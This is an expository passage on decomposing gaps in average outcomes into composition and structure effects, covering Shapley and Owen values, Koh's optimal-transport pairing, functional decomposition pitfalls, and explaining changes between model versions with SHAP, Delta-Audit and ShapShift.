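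The alternative is to report the interaction separately, as in the three-part split. Biewen does this for the difference in log wages between the German services sector and the rest of the economy, which is 0.145. Workers' characteristics and the returns to them each contribute 0.083, and the interaction is −0.021. (The text prints −0.211, but the other figures require −0.021.) The interaction arises partly because women earn less in services but make up a larger share of the workforce there, and partly because long tenure with an employer raises wages more in services but workers there have less of it. Shapley averaging would give about 0.073 to each factor without showing either of these effects.

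### The case for averaging

Biewen argues that reporting the interactions is more informative, but explicitly doesn't claim that the Shapley value is wrong or unreasonable. Its defenders' best argument is that readers often need a split with one part per factor, so the interaction has to be assigned to the factors somehow. Giving all of it to one factor is also a choice, and usually harder to justify than dividing it equally.

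When the interaction is reported separately, the parts still depend on which group is the starting point, as they did in the wage example, although Biewen calls the method path-independent. The Shapley value is the same whichever group is the starting point. The choice hardly matters for German inequality, because the earlier year is a natural starting point for a change over time. Two hospitals have no natural starting point, so the Shapley value has an advantage there. It also stays readable with many factors, whereas reporting interactions separately can produce 1,013 interaction terms for ten factors.

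The average is useful only if it describes something the reader wants to know. No single switch in the wage example changes average pay by 5 dollars. If Hospital A adopted B's care for its own patients, its death rate would fall by 1.6 points, not by the Shapley figure of 1.45. Shorrocks interprets a factor's share as its marginal effect averaged over all possible situations. That works as a description of the gap, but a hospital making a decision is in only one of those situations.

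### Publishing the average with both orders

With two players, the analyst can meet most of these objections by also reporting the composition effect under each order, which is the average plus or minus half the interaction. The wage result becomes "5 dollars, or 4 to 6 depending on the order", and the intensive-care result becomes "0.007, or −0.007 to 0.021". The reader still gets a single split that adds up to the gap, and can see that the wage result is fairly robust to the order while the intensive-care result changes sign.

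This format also makes sign flips easy to spot. An effect changes sign between the two orders when half the interaction is larger in size than the effect's average over the two orders. In the intensive-care data, the interaction is −0.028. Half its size, 0.014, is larger than the composition average of 0.007 but smaller than the structure average of 0.028, so only the composition effect changes sign. When an effect changes sign, it would be better to report the two separate results first and the average afterwards, if at all.

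The range from 4 to 6 would be just as wide with unlimited data, so it is not a confidence interval, and each figure still needs its own standard error.

With three or more factors, the analyst can report the lowest and highest results across all orders alongside the Shapley value, as Biewen does for Germany, and add any large interactions. Audoly and colleagues advocate averaging, but they also praise a study that used one order in its main text and showed the results for several others.

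### Choices that the axioms leave open

The axioms give a unique answer only after the analyst has decided what the players are and how to calculate the value of each set of players. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) examines this for the related problem of dividing a model's prediction for one person among that person's features. Researchers had cited Shapley's uniqueness proof to justify several methods that gave very different results.

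In one of their examples, the model squares a feature y and ignores a second feature x. Half of the people have x = 1 and y = 1, and nearly all the rest have x = 1 and y = 2. One very rare person has x = 5 and y = 5. The model predicts 25 for that person and about 2.5 on average, which leaves a difference of about 22.5 to divide between x and y.

An analyst could define the value of a set of features as the average prediction for everyone who shares those features with the rare person. Nobody else has x = 5, so x alone identifies this person and raises the value from 2.5 to 25, as does y alone. The Shapley value therefore gives 11.25 to each feature, even though the model ignores x. Alternatively, the analyst could start with another person's features and replace them one at a time with the rare person's. Changing x then never changes the prediction, so x receives nothing.

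Both results are correct Shapley values. Despite appearances, the first satisfies the null-player axiom, because the axiom concerns the values of the sets, and x changes those. Likewise, on real data from 442 diabetes patients, the first method gave non-zero amounts to the seven of ten features that a lasso model did not use. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that, because the values can be chosen in different ways, the uniqueness result is meaningless as an argument for any one method.

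The two-player decomposition involves fewer such choices because the four averages are the obvious values. But the analyst still has to estimate the two crossed averages. The Shapley value uses both, while a single-reference decomposition uses only one, so common support must hold in both directions. An error of 1 dollar in either crossed average shifts the averaged composition effect by 50 cents.

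When the analyst wants to attribute the gap to individual features, the choice of players affects the result. Suppose A's employer pays a bonus of 6 dollars an hour to workers who have both a degree and a licence. All of A's workers have both, none of B's has either, and B's employer pays no bonus. Pay is otherwise the same, so the gap is 6 dollars, and it appears only after the analyst has switched the function and both features from B's to A's. With population and function as the players, the Shapley value assigns 3 dollars to each. With function, degree and licence as the players, it assigns 2 dollars to each, so the features account for 4 dollars of the gap and the function for 2.

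The workers and their pay are the same in both calculations. The problem doesn't arise with linear wage equations, because each interaction involves the function and only one feature, and both versions assign half of it to the function. A flexible model can learn bonuses of this kind, and then dividing the population into features also changes the structure effect. The Owen value prevents this by first dividing the gap between the function and the population, so the function's share stays at 3 dollars however many features there are.

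## Dividing the composition effect among features

If sicker patients account for 2 points of the gap between two hospitals, a doctor will want to know whether age, blood pressure or something else is responsible. When the model lacks the separate terms of a linear equation, the analyst has to switch features from group B's values to group A's and record how the average prediction changes. Fortin and colleagues describe two ways of doing this, both flawed.

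The analyst can switch one feature, record the change and switch it back before trying the next. The order then doesn't matter, but the features' shares need not add up to the composition effect. If the analyst instead leaves each feature switched until the whole population has changed, the shares do add up, but each depends on which features came before it. Fortin and colleagues give the example of the decline of American unions between 1980 and 2000. If unions matter most in manufacturing, their decline has a larger estimated effect on inequality with the 1980 mix of industries than with the 2000 mix.

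Suppose employers A and B set hourly pay, in dollars, from a worker's skill grade, x1, and seniority grade, x2. Employer A multiplies the grades, so f_A = x1 × x2, and employer B adds them, so f_B = x1 + x2. Every worker at A has skill grade 3 and seniority grade 4 and earns $12. Every worker at B has skill grade 1 and seniority grade 2 and earns $3, so the gap is $9.

With A's formula as the reference, moving from B's grades to A's raises pay from 2 to 12 dollars, a composition effect of 10. Raising only the skill grade adds 4 dollars, and raising only the seniority grade adds 2. The remaining 4 dollars appear only when both grades rise, so measuring each feature separately leaves them unassigned. If the analyst raises skill first and then seniority, skill gets 4 dollars and seniority gets 6. In the opposite order, skill gets 8 and seniority gets 2.

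Fortin and colleagues also describe a reweighting method that in effect switches every feature last. The analyst reweights one group's members to match the other group on all the features, repeats this with one feature left out, and takes the difference between the two averages as that feature's share. The analyst doesn't have to choose an order, but the shares still don't add up to the composition effect. In the pay example, switching each grade last gives 8 dollars for skill and 6 for seniority, which together exceed the composition effect by 4 dollars. Fortin and colleagues consider the method more suitable when only one feature is of interest.

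Some features have a natural order. Fortin and colleagues cite a study of young people's outcomes by Altonji, Bharadwaj and Lange, who argued for switching gender and race before test scores and schooling, which come later in life. An intensive-care patient's heart rate and temperature at admission have no such order.

### Keeping the features together

Averaging over the orders solves both problems, but the result depends on which orders the analyst includes. With the function, skill and seniority as three separate players, there are six:

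| Order of switching | Function | Skill | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function, skill, seniority | −1 | 4 | 6 |
| Function, seniority, skill | −1 | 8 | 2 |
| Skill, seniority, function | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Seniority, skill, function | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Skill, function, seniority | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Seniority, function, skill | −1 | 8 | 2 |
| **Average of all six (Shapley value)** | 4/3 | 13/3 | 10/3 |
| **Average of the first four (Owen value)** | 2 | 4 | 3 |

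Every row adds up to 9. With only two players, function and population, the structure effect is 2 and the composition effect is 7. As in the bonus example, making each feature a separate player changes the split, here to 4/3 and 23/3. The difference comes from the fifth and sixth orders, in which the employer's formula changes while a worker has one grade from A and the other from B.

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, leaves those orders out. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as the Shapley calculation restricted to orders in which each group's players come one after another. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) notes that this is equivalent to dividing the total first among the groups and then within each, so the players' shares always add up to their group's share, as 4 and 3 add up to 7 in the table.

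Koh builds a decomposition on this, which he calls a switching game. One player switches the function, and each of the others switches one feature. The function forms one group and the features form the other. Each order of the features therefore occurs once with the function already switched and once with it not yet switched, so the analyst can average the two functions and run an ordinary Shapley calculation with the features as the only players. In the example, the averaged function predicts 2.5 dollars for B's workers and 9.5 for A's. Skill contributes 3 dollars when it is switched first and 5 when it is switched second, for an average of 4.

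Grouping features in the same way is also useful. Suppose the model represents education by four indicator variables. If each is a separate player, some calculations will involve a person with two levels of education or none. Making education a single player avoids this. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* also mentions the Winter value, which handles groups nested inside larger groups. As of 2022, machine-learning researchers had not yet adopted it.

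### Hybrid inputs

Between the start and end of each order, the analyst needs predictions for people with some features from A and the rest from B. Koh calls these combinations hybrid covariate vectors (*hybrid inputs* here). In the pay example, the analyst can make them in only one way, because all workers within a group are alike. Usually workers within a group differ, so the analyst has to decide which worker's skill to combine with which worker's seniority.

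Suppose now that both employers multiply the grades, so there is no structure effect. Half of B's workers have grades 1 and 1 and the other half have 3 and 3, so they earn 5 dollars on average. All of A's workers have seniority grade 4, but half have skill grade 2 and half have 4, so they earn 12 on average. The composition effect is 7 dollars. To divide it, the analyst has to know what workers with A's skill and B's seniority would earn:

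| How the analyst pairs A's workers with B's | Average pay with A's skill and B's seniority | Skill's share | Seniority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low skill with low, high with high | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| At random | 6 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Low skill with high, high with low | 5 | 2 | 5 |

All three pairings use the same workers, and no amount of extra data would help choose between them. The data show how skill and seniority are related within A and within B, but A's skill and B's seniority never occur in the same person.

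The pairing never affects the two-part split into composition and structure, which uses only complete members of A or B. Koh also proves that the pairing does not affect the features' shares if the average of the two functions is a sum of one term per feature, with no interactions, as it is when both functions are linear.

Some hybrid inputs are also implausible. If the features include age and years of work experience, a hybrid may be a 25-year-old with 30 years of experience. Neither group contains such a person, so the model has to extrapolate. This can happen even if the two groups overlap well on each feature separately. Dividing the composition effect among features therefore relies on predictions for hybrid inputs, which estimating the total doesn't require.

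Fortin and colleagues' reweighting method changes how common a feature is among people who share all the other features, so it doesn't need to pair people and transfer a feature from one to the other. For example, if 50 percent of manufacturing workers and 10 percent of other workers belong to a union, and manufacturing shrinks from 40 to 20 percent of the workforce, union membership falls from 26 to 18 percent even though the rate within each group hasn't changed. Reweighting union membership with industry held fixed therefore attributes none of the resulting change in pay to unions, whereas switching membership separately attributes some of it to them because the overall rate has fallen.

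Which is right depends on whether the reader wants to know the pay change from the whole decline in membership or only from the part that the loss of manufacturing jobs doesn't explain. The reweighting method also needs counterparts among A's workers, so it can't be used in the pay example, where none of them has a seniority grade of 1 or 3.

### Pairing similar people

Koh's proposal is to pair people who resemble each other as closely as possible. The distance between two people is the sum over features of

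((A's value − B's value) / standard deviation)²

where the squared standard deviation is the average of the two groups' variances. An algorithm then finds the pairs with the smallest total distance. This is an *optimal-transport* problem, a type of calculation that originally concerned moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. If the groups are the same size, each person gets one partner, and otherwise some people share theirs. In the second pay example, the algorithm chooses the pairing in the first row, with low skill matched to low and high to high, so skill's share is 3 dollars.

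Koh justifies the choice with three conditions for an acceptable pairing rule:

- If the two populations are identical, the rule pairs everyone with someone exactly like themselves.
- Exchanging the labels A and B leaves the pairs unchanged.
- Listing the features in a different order leaves the pairs unchanged.

Random pairing satisfies the second and third conditions but not the first. Suppose both groups consist of B's workers from the second pay example. Random pairing then creates workers with one grade of 1 and one of 3, who exist in neither group. Average pay falls from 5 to 4 dollars when the analyst switches the first grade, and returns to 5 when the analyst switches the second. Pairing identical workers keeps average pay at 5.

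This seems a reasonable argument for pairing similar people, but it doesn't favor Koh's measure of similarity over others. Koh acknowledges that the conditions may allow more than one pairing. The measure gives every feature the same weight after rescaling, whether or not it affects the outcome. If the analyst adds hair length to a study of pay and the models ignore it, hair length receives no share, but it can change who is paired with whom, and so change the shares of skill and seniority. Including two nearly identical measures of health would make health count twice in the pairing. An analyst who reports shares for single features should therefore repeat the calculation with random pairing, and treat large differences as a sign that the shares depend on the pairing assumption.

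### Sampling the orders

The number of values to compute doubles with each added player. Twenty features have about a million combinations of switched and unswitched features, and 53 have about 9 quadrillion, so an exact calculation soon becomes impossible. The usual remedy is to draw some orders at random and average over those:

1. Shuffle the features.
2. Switch them one at a time in that order, and record the change in the average prediction at each step.
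3. Repeat with new shuffles, and average each feature's changes.

Sampling the orders causes error only in how the composition effect is divided among the features. The sampled shares always add up exactly to the composition effect, even if the analyst draws only one order, because the steps in each order lead from B's population all the way to A's. In the first pay example, a single order gives either 3 dollars to skill and 4 to seniority, or 5 to skill and 2 to seniority, and both pairs add up to 7.

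Koh's method can also determine how many orders to draw. It draws a pilot batch to estimate how much the changes vary, calculates how many orders the desired precision requires, and then draws that many new ones. Reusing the pilot orders could introduce a bias, because the number of orders depends on their results.

Economists were already using random feature orders. Robert Fairlie introduced a method for yes-or-no outcomes in a 1999 study of self-employment among African Americans. It originally required the analyst to specify the order of the features. Fairlie revised it in *Addressing Path Dependence and Incorporating Sample Weights in the Nonlinear Blinder-Oaxaca Decomposition* (2017). According to Fairlie's web page *non linear decomposition code*, the revised method randomises both the order of the features and the matching of the two groups. Fairlie's method estimates the outcome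 with a logit, probit or similar model, whereas Koh's accepts any prediction function.

### Linear regression against machine learning

Koh tested the method on simulated data, where the true functions are known. The data had 5, 10, 15 or 20 features, and the true functions were linear or curved, with or without interactions between features. Koh trained a linear regression, two gradient-boosting models (XGBoost and LightGBM) and two neural networks, each on 1,000 people per group, and then decomposed the gap in new samples of 100 or 200 people per group. Koh ran each experiment 100 times.

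When the true functions were linear without interactions, linear regression was almost as accurate as using the true functions. The machine-learning models did worse, and their errors tended to grow with the number of features. For the other three kinds of function, linear regression had large errors and the machine-learning models had much smaller ones. This was true of both the split into two parts and the features' shares. Models with more accurate predictions also produced more accurate decompositions.

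The machine-learning models' errors may have grown with the number of features partly because the two groups also moved further apart. In Koh's design, the distance between the groups' means rises from 1.9 with five features to 3.9 with twenty, where each feature has a standard deviation of 1, so the models had to predict further from their training data. Koh also averaged the models' predictions directly. Adding the doubly robust correction might have reduced the errors in the two-part split.

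The results for single features are also limited because Koh calculated the "true" shares with the same optimal-transport pairing that the method uses. The experiment therefore measures how well each model recovers the shares under that pairing, but it can't show whether the pairing is good.

A second experiment compared pairing rules by giving both groups exactly the same people, so that switching features should have no effect at any stage. Koh used the true functions, to exclude errors from the models:

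| Pairing | Typical change in the average prediction | Time to divide the effect among 15 features, 200 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | zero, apart from rounding | 2.9 seconds |
| Smoothed optimal transport | 0.0003 to 0.0013 | about 470 seconds |
| Random | 0.21 to 0.32 | about 470 seconds |

The smoothed version is a common approximation that pairs each person with many partners. Optimal transport is much faster because it uses only 200 pairs, while the alternatives use all 40,000. Finding the pairs took less than 0.03 seconds. An analyst could also speed up random pairing by drawing a few hundred pairs instead of using every possible one, but this would add some sampling error.

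The middle column makes random pairing look worse than it is. When the populations are identical, the changes cancel across the different orders, and Koh proves that every feature's share is zero under all three rules. The experiment shows that optimal transport gives more sensible intermediate steps, but it doesn't test which rule gives better shares when the groups differ.

Sampling the orders reduced accuracy very little. With 1,000 orders, the sampled shares had a correlation above 0.999 with the exact shares and typically differed from them by about 2 percent. The exact calculation took between 0.7 and 4.5 seconds for 15 features. Sampling was about four times faster and took at most 3 seconds for 20 features.

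### Gut bacteria and body mass

Koh's example with real data uses the body mass index (BMI) of men aged 30 to 70 in the American Gut Project, a study in which members of the public send in stool samples. The 730 British men had an average BMI of 24.91 and the 1,864 American men had 25.44, a gap of −0.53. The features were the relative amounts of 53 genera of bacteria. Koh used LightGBM for the decomposition because it had the smallest prediction error of the five models.

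The structure effect was −0.428, or 81 percent of the gap, and the composition effect was −0.100, or 19 percent. Koh attributes much of the lower British BMI to differences in how bacteria relate to BMI, which might reflect genetics or physiology. He says the structure effect also includes everything the models left out, such as age, diet and exercise.

The models' accuracy is another reason for caution. Their typical prediction errors ranged from 4.16 BMI points for LightGBM to 4.19 for XGBoost, with linear regression at 4.18. The published significance test of the gap implies that BMI has a standard deviation of roughly 4 within each country, so the bacteria seem to predict a man's BMI hardly better than his country's average does. A model that learned nothing from the bacteria would predict 24.91 for every British man and 25.44 for every American, and the decomposition would assign 100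 percent of the gap to structure. The 81 percent result may therefore mean mainly that these bacteria don't predict BMI well.

The largest shares for single genera, 0.076 for *Corynebacterium* and −0.065 for *Finegoldia*, nearly cancel. The ten largest shares add up to −0.028 and the other 43 to −0.072, so most of the composition effect comes from many small shares. Koh highlights two genera that earlier research had linked to lower weight. *Bifidobacterium* was slightly scarcer in the British men (1.47 percent of their bacteria against 1.58) and contributed 0.044. *Akkermansia* was more common in them (2.44 percent against 2.08) and contributed −0.021. Both signs agree with the earlier research, and Koh suggests that both genera may be worth studying as targets for diets or probiotics.

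Koh gives standard errors of at most 0.00011 for the shares, but these cover only the random choice of orders. They don't include the uncertainty from sampling these particular men or from fitting the models, which Koh leaves to future work. It is therefore unclear whether 0.044, or even the whole composition effect, differs from zero.

Koh expressed the amount of each genus on a logarithmic scale relative to the average of all 53, so every man's 53 values add up to zero. A hybrid with some values from a British man and the rest from an American usually doesn't add up to zero, so it describes a combination of bacteria that can't exist. Koh therefore subtracted the hybrid's average from each of its values before making a prediction. As a result, switching one genus also slightly changes the values of the other 52, and that genus's share includes the effect of those changes.

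The orders and pairs probably mattered here only because of the repair. The best LightGBM models used trees with a single split, so each tree depended on one genus and the prediction was a sum of one term per genus. Without the repair, by Koh's theorem, each genus's share would have been the same under any pairing, and the analyst could have read the shares off the models as in a linear regression. The pairing took half a second, and the calculation with the repair then took 18 minutes on one processor thread, using 646 random orders. A test on data whose features interact strongly would be useful.

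### Breaking up the function

Another approach breaks each function into a sum of a constant, a piece for each feature, a piece for each pair of features, and so on, so that it resembles a linear equation again. The analyst can then compare A's piece for each feature with B's to divide the structure effect as well. In *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues show that two popular ways of making the pieces can give misleading results. Their test is that every piece of the structure effect should be zero if the two groups have the same function.

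*Functional ANOVA* (for "analysis of variance") defines the pieces so that each one except the constant averages zero over the group's own population. Suppose both groups are paid 3 dollars plus 1 dollar per year of experience, and experience averages 10 years in A and 6 in B. A's constant is then 13 and its experience piece is experience minus 10, while B's constant is 9 and its experience piece is experience minus 6. Over B's population, A's experience piece averages −4 and B's averages zero, so the analyst would conclude that A's employer rewards experience less, although both groups have the same pay formula.

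For each feature, the method of *accumulated local effects* estimates how much a small increase changes the prediction, averages that over the population, and adds up the small changes. Quintero and colleagues apply it to a function that multiplies two features. The first feature's effect then depends on the second, so the method gives the first a slope equal to the second's average. If the second feature averages 0 in B and 5 in A, the first appears to have no effect in B and a strong effect in A. If the first feature averages 1 in B, the method attributes 5 units of the gap to a change in the function, even though the function hasn't changed.

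The constant or another piece always contains an offsetting error. In the functional ANOVA example, the constants differ by +4, which cancels the −4 for experience, so the total structure effect is still zero. The errors mislead only readers who interpret the pieces separately, but the reason for dividing the effect is to allow that interpretation.

Such errors are also the norm. Quintero and colleagues prove that, for functions with a separate term for each of several independent features, functional ANOVA avoids them only if every term has the same average in both populations, in which case there is no composition effect to divide. The method is guaranteed to avoid them for every possible function only if the two populations are identical. For discrete features, Quintero and colleagues also prove, under some technical conditions, that any method that never makes these errors must have pieces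 that don't depend on the population. They conjecture that the same holds for continuous features. Their results apply to a fixed order of switching, and they leave averaging over orders to later work.

An older version of functional ANOVA passes the test because it gives every combination of feature values equal weight. But many of those combinations don't exist, and a flexible model's predictions for them can be nonsense. Newer methods use the real population to avoid this problem.

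A possible compromise would be to split both functions into pieces over one pooled population. Identical functions would then have identical pieces, and every combination of features would belong to a real person. Both functions would still need to make reasonable predictions for the other group's members, and the pieces would depend on each group's weight in the pool.

### Why the structure effect is harder to divide

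Koh's method doesn't divide the structure effect among features. Once the analyst has chosen a pairing, they can switch a worker's skill grade from B's value to A's, but they can't switch only the part of a function that concerns skill, because a function with interactions has no such part. Fortin and colleagues make this point about models with many interactions, and conclude that any division of the structure effect involves arbitrary choices that depend on the question.

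In the first pay example, an extra skill grade is worth 1 dollar under B's formula. Under A's formula it is worth 2 dollars to a worker with seniority grade 2, and 4 dollars to one with seniority grade 4. An analyst could replace A's formula with the linear equation that fits it best near a chosen pair of grades, and compare that equation's coefficients with B's:

| Grades at which the analyst compares the formulas | Intercept | Skill | Seniority | Structure effect |
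|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's (1 and 2) | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A's (3 and 4) | −12 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

Averaging the two rows gives 5 dollars for skill, 4 for seniority and −7 for the intercept, which add up to the structure effect of 2. But these figures depend on an arbitrary zero point, as they do in a linear equation. Numbering the skill grades from 0 instead of 1 would move 2 dollars from skill to the intercept. With a flexible function, the figures also depend on where we choose to measure each feature's effect.

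The analyst can still describe how the two functions differ without dividing the difference among features. Workers with grades 1 and 2 earn 1 dollar less under A's formula than under B's, and workers with grades 3 and 4 earn 5 dollars more. These figures don't depend on how the employers number the grades.

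## Explaining why a new model gives different predictions

A bank's average credit score can change because the bank used a new model, scored different applicants, or both. The change is entirely a structure effect if only the model changed, and entirely a composition effect if only the applicants did. The analyst needs to separate the two effects only if both changed, either by choosing which change to apply first or by averaging the results from both orders. The totals for the two effects don't show which features the new model treats differently or which kinds of applicants have become more common.

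### Subtracting one model's attributions from the other's

An *attribution* is the part of a prediction that a method assigns to one feature. SHAP, a widely used software package, computes Shapley attributions for one person's prediction, with the features as players. It starts from the *baseline*, which is the model's average prediction for a set of other people called the *background data*, and switches the features to the person's own values. The attributions therefore add up to the person's prediction minus the baseline. An obvious way to explain why a new model gives a different prediction is to subtract the old model's attributions from the new model's.

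For a linear model, a feature's attribution is its slope times the difference between the person's value and the background mean, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). Suppose an employer's old pay model predicts 3 + x dollars an hour for x years of experience, and its new model predicts 2 + 1.5x. (These are the equations of groups B and A in the wage example.) For a worker with 10 years, the prediction rises from 13 to 17 dollars. If the background data average 6 years for both models, the predictions break down as follows:

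- Old model: a baseline of 9, plus 1 × (10 − 6) = 4 for experience.
- New model: a baseline of 11, plus 1.5 × (10 − 6) = 6 for experience.

The baseline accounts for 2 dollars of the 4-dollar change, and experience accounts for the other 2. The new model predicts 2 dollars more for the average background worker, and it adds 50 cents more for each of the four years of experience this worker has above the background average.

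Now suppose the analyst explains each model with its own training data as the background, and the workers in the new training data average 10 years of experience. The new baseline is 17 and the new attribution for experience is zero, so subtracting the old values gives 8 for the baseline and −4 for experience. The total is still 4, but experience seems to matter less even though the new model gives it more weight. Even if retraining had left the equation at 3 + x, so that no prediction changed, experience would get −4 and the baseline +4.

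The linearity axiom justifies the subtraction when both models use the same background. The difference between the models is a function, 0.5x − 1, and explaining it directly also gives 2 and 2. If the backgrounds differ, the result combines the change in the model with a change in the people used for comparison.

This mistake is easy to make because SHAP's explainer for tree-based models treats the background data as optional. If the analyst supplies none, the software uses the number of training cases that went down each branch, which is stored in the model. A model retrained on newer data then has a new background, and the output may not show this. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) warns that a different background dataset changes the distribution that SHAP approximates. The analyst should pass the same background rows to both models, since even two random samples from the same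 population add noise. The analyst should also check the scale, because the default attributions for some classifiers are in log-odds, so a change of 0.5 doesn't mean 50 percentage points.

### Where each method puts zero

The Blinder-Oaxaca terms for the same change are different again. As in the wage example, they are −1 for the intercept and 5 for experience.

| Experience at which the attributions start | Baseline or intercept | Experience |
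|---|---|---|
| 6 years for both models | 2 | 2 |
| 6 years for the old model, 10 for the new | 8 | −4 |
| 0 years for both models (Blinder-Oaxaca) | −1 | 5 |

The three rows differ only in the experience level treated as zero. The subtraction gives the Blinder-Oaxaca terms when the background consists of workers with no experience. Moving the zero from 0 to 6 years for both models transfers 6 × 0.5 = 3 dollars from experience to the baseline, as in Jann's rule for the structure effect. Moving it from 6 to 10 years for the new model alone transfers another 4 × 1.5 = 6 dollars, which is the full value of four years under the new model, although only the difference between the models should matter.

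Any common zero gives a valid comparison, but some are more useful. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that an attribution explains why a prediction differs from the predictions for particular *reference inputs*, so the analyst should choose those to fit the question. In the pay example, a union that wants to know how the new model rewards long service could sensibly use new recruits as the reference. The union would learn that recruits lose a dollar and that this worker's ten years are worth 5 dollars more than before. Current staff are a better reference for a worker who wants to know how she fares relative to her colleagues.

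Merrick and Taly describe a loan application that a model rejected with a default risk of 0.28. Compared with all applicants, whose average risk is 0.14, recently opened accounts contribute 0.10, while the credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contribute zero after rounding. Compared with accepted applicants, whose average is 0.05, those three features contribute 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The second comparison seems closer to what the applicant would want to know.

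Merrick and Taly also prove that the attributions for a background dataset are the average of those from comparing the person with each background member separately. This average can hide large effects of opposite sign. In a model of bicycle hire, the time of day contributed only 3 rentals to a prediction of 210 for 9 p.m. But it had the largest attribution in more than 60 percent of the individual comparisons, and its attribution averaged +140 against one cluster of hours and −247 against another. An analyst who subtracts attributions should therefore also look at how the differences vary across the background.

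Two of their toy models can serve as the old and new versions. The old one recommends every man who applies to a moving company, and the new one recommends only men who are good at lifting. Both score a man who lifts well at 1, so his prediction hasn't changed. With their pool of applicants as the common background, the baseline falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the attribution for being male falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and the attribution for lifting rises from 0 to 0.45. These changes add up to zero, so comparing only the predictions would miss that lifting now matters for this applicant.

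### Auditing an update with Delta-Audit

Hemmat and Fatemi's method, Delta-Audit, applies subtraction to whole test sets, using *occlusion* instead of Shapley values. It replaces one feature at a time with its average in the training data (or averages the results for the mean and the median) and records how far the model's score falls. This needs far fewer predictions than a Shapley calculation, but the attributions need not add up when features interact. Delta-Audit uses the same replacement values for both versions of the model, which avoids the background problem, and scores both on the class that the new version predicts.

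The main measures are:

- **Size:** the sum of the absolute changes in the attributions.
- **Overlap:** how far the two versions' ten most important features coincide, where 1 means that they are the same ten.
- **Redistribution:** the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two sets of shares, applied to the features' shares of the total attribution.
- **Additivity error:** the average distance between the sum of the attribution changes and the change in the score.
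- **Coupling:** the correlation, across test cases, between the size of the attribution changes and the size of the change in the score.

Hemmat and Fatemi tested three updates to each of five kinds of model on three small datasets, which makes 45 settings. The datasets contain breast tumours, wines and handwritten digits, and the updates changed settings such as the depth of the trees. The averages were:

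| Kind of model | Size | Additivity error | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Support vector machine | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| Gradient boosting | 9.3 | 5.0 | 0.17 |
| Nearest neighbours | 19.4 | 18.0 | 0.42 |
| Random forest | 36.2 | 29.6 | 0.81 |

Limiting the depth of a random forest on the tumour data produced the largest change in size, with a coupling of 0.94. Deepening the trees of a gradient-boosting model on the same data produced the largest redistribution, 0.357, but a coupling of only 0.35.

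The high figures for random forests and nearest neighbours are probably due partly to the scale. These models are scored by the log-odds of the predicted probability, with a constant of one billionth to keep the score finite. If all 100 trees in a forest agree, the score is about 20.7, but if one tree changes its vote, the score drops to 4.6. A small change in probability can therefore look like a very large change in the model.

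The additivity error also has a flaw, because it omits the baseline. In the pay example with 6 years as the replacement value, the attribution changes by 2 dollars and the prediction by 4. The additivity error would be 2 dollars, although both models are linear and their attributions are exact. Hemmat and Fatemi recommend a method with additive attributions when the error is high, but those attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, so the 2-dollar error would remain.

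Five updates left the ten most important features unchanged and had an additivity error of zero. Hemmat and Fatemi describe these updates as sanity checks, and they can't be much more, because the settings in each pair produce essentially the same model. On the wine data, for instance, two rules for how many of the 13 features a tree may consider at each split both give 3. An equally trivial change to a support vector machine on the same data had a coupling of 0.96. Coupling is a correlation, so it ignores the size of the change and can be high even for rounding errors. It therefore means little unless the change is large enough to matter.

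Hemmat and Fatemi suggest treating an update as risky if its redistribution exceeds 0.15, or if its coupling is below 0.2 and its size is medium or large. They present these thresholds as defaults for small tables of data. None of the 45 updates was known to be harmful, so the experiments can't show whether the thresholds would flag a harmful one. Delta-Audit seems most useful for finding updates that need a closer look.

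### Explaining the same model's response to new inputs

When the model stays the same and the average prediction moves, the inputs must have changed. The previous section divided this composition effect among features, which required hybrid inputs that combine one person's features with another's. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) avoids hybrid inputs by dividing the effect among changes in subgroup sizes instead.

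A decision tree defines the subgroups. Suppose a bank's model first splits applicants by whether they have a job, then splits those with a job by whether they earn more than $50,000. It predicts a 10 percent chance of approval for applicants without a job, 40 percent for employed applicants who earn $50,000 or less, and 80 percent for employed applicants who earn more. The share of applicants with a job then rises from 60 to 80 percent, and among those with a job, the share earning more than $50,000 rises from 50 to 75 percent. As a result, the average prediction rises from 40 to 58 percent.

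The players are the two shares. If employment changes first, it adds 10 points and income adds 8. If income changes first, it adds 6 points and employment adds 12. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 11 points for employment and 7 for income. Each share is a *conditional probability*, the proportion of a subgroup that passes the next test in the tree. Bewley and colleagues prefer conditional probabilities to the subgroups' shares of all applicants because the latter must add up to 100 percent. Changing one would require adjusting the others, and there is no obviously correct way to do that.

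A single tree can't fully describe a random forest or a neural network. People in the same subgroup may get different predictions, so a subgroup's average can move even if its size doesn't change. ShapShift treats all such movements as one more player and reports its Shapley value as the unexplained part. For a forest, it repeats the calculation for every tree and keeps the tree with the smallest unexplained part. For a neural network, it grows a new tree, choosing splits that keep each subgroup's average prediction as similar as possible across the two populations.

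Bewley and colleagues illustrate the method with several datasets:

- A model of Californian house prices predicts $60,400 more in high-income areas than in low-income ones. More than half of this comes from two changes: more houses have over six rooms, and fewer of those large houses have more than one bedroom.
- A random forest's predicted rate of malignant breast tumours was 25.3 points lower for cases reported after January 1989 than for cases from that month. The unexplained share was 31.2 percent with the worst tree and 0.4 percent with the best, which attributes most of the fall to one change in the appearance of the cells.
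- A neural network predicts diabetes 8.3 points more often for people with a high-risk family history. A ten-leaf tree grown in the usual way left 73 percent of this difference unexplained, against 8.1 percent with the new splitting rule.

The main test used 250 shifts between US states and years in census data, with models predicting outcomes such as income, employment and health coverage. Each explanation had seven subgroup changes. The method always explains single trees completely. For forests, gradient boosting and neural networks, the average unexplained share was below 6 percent.

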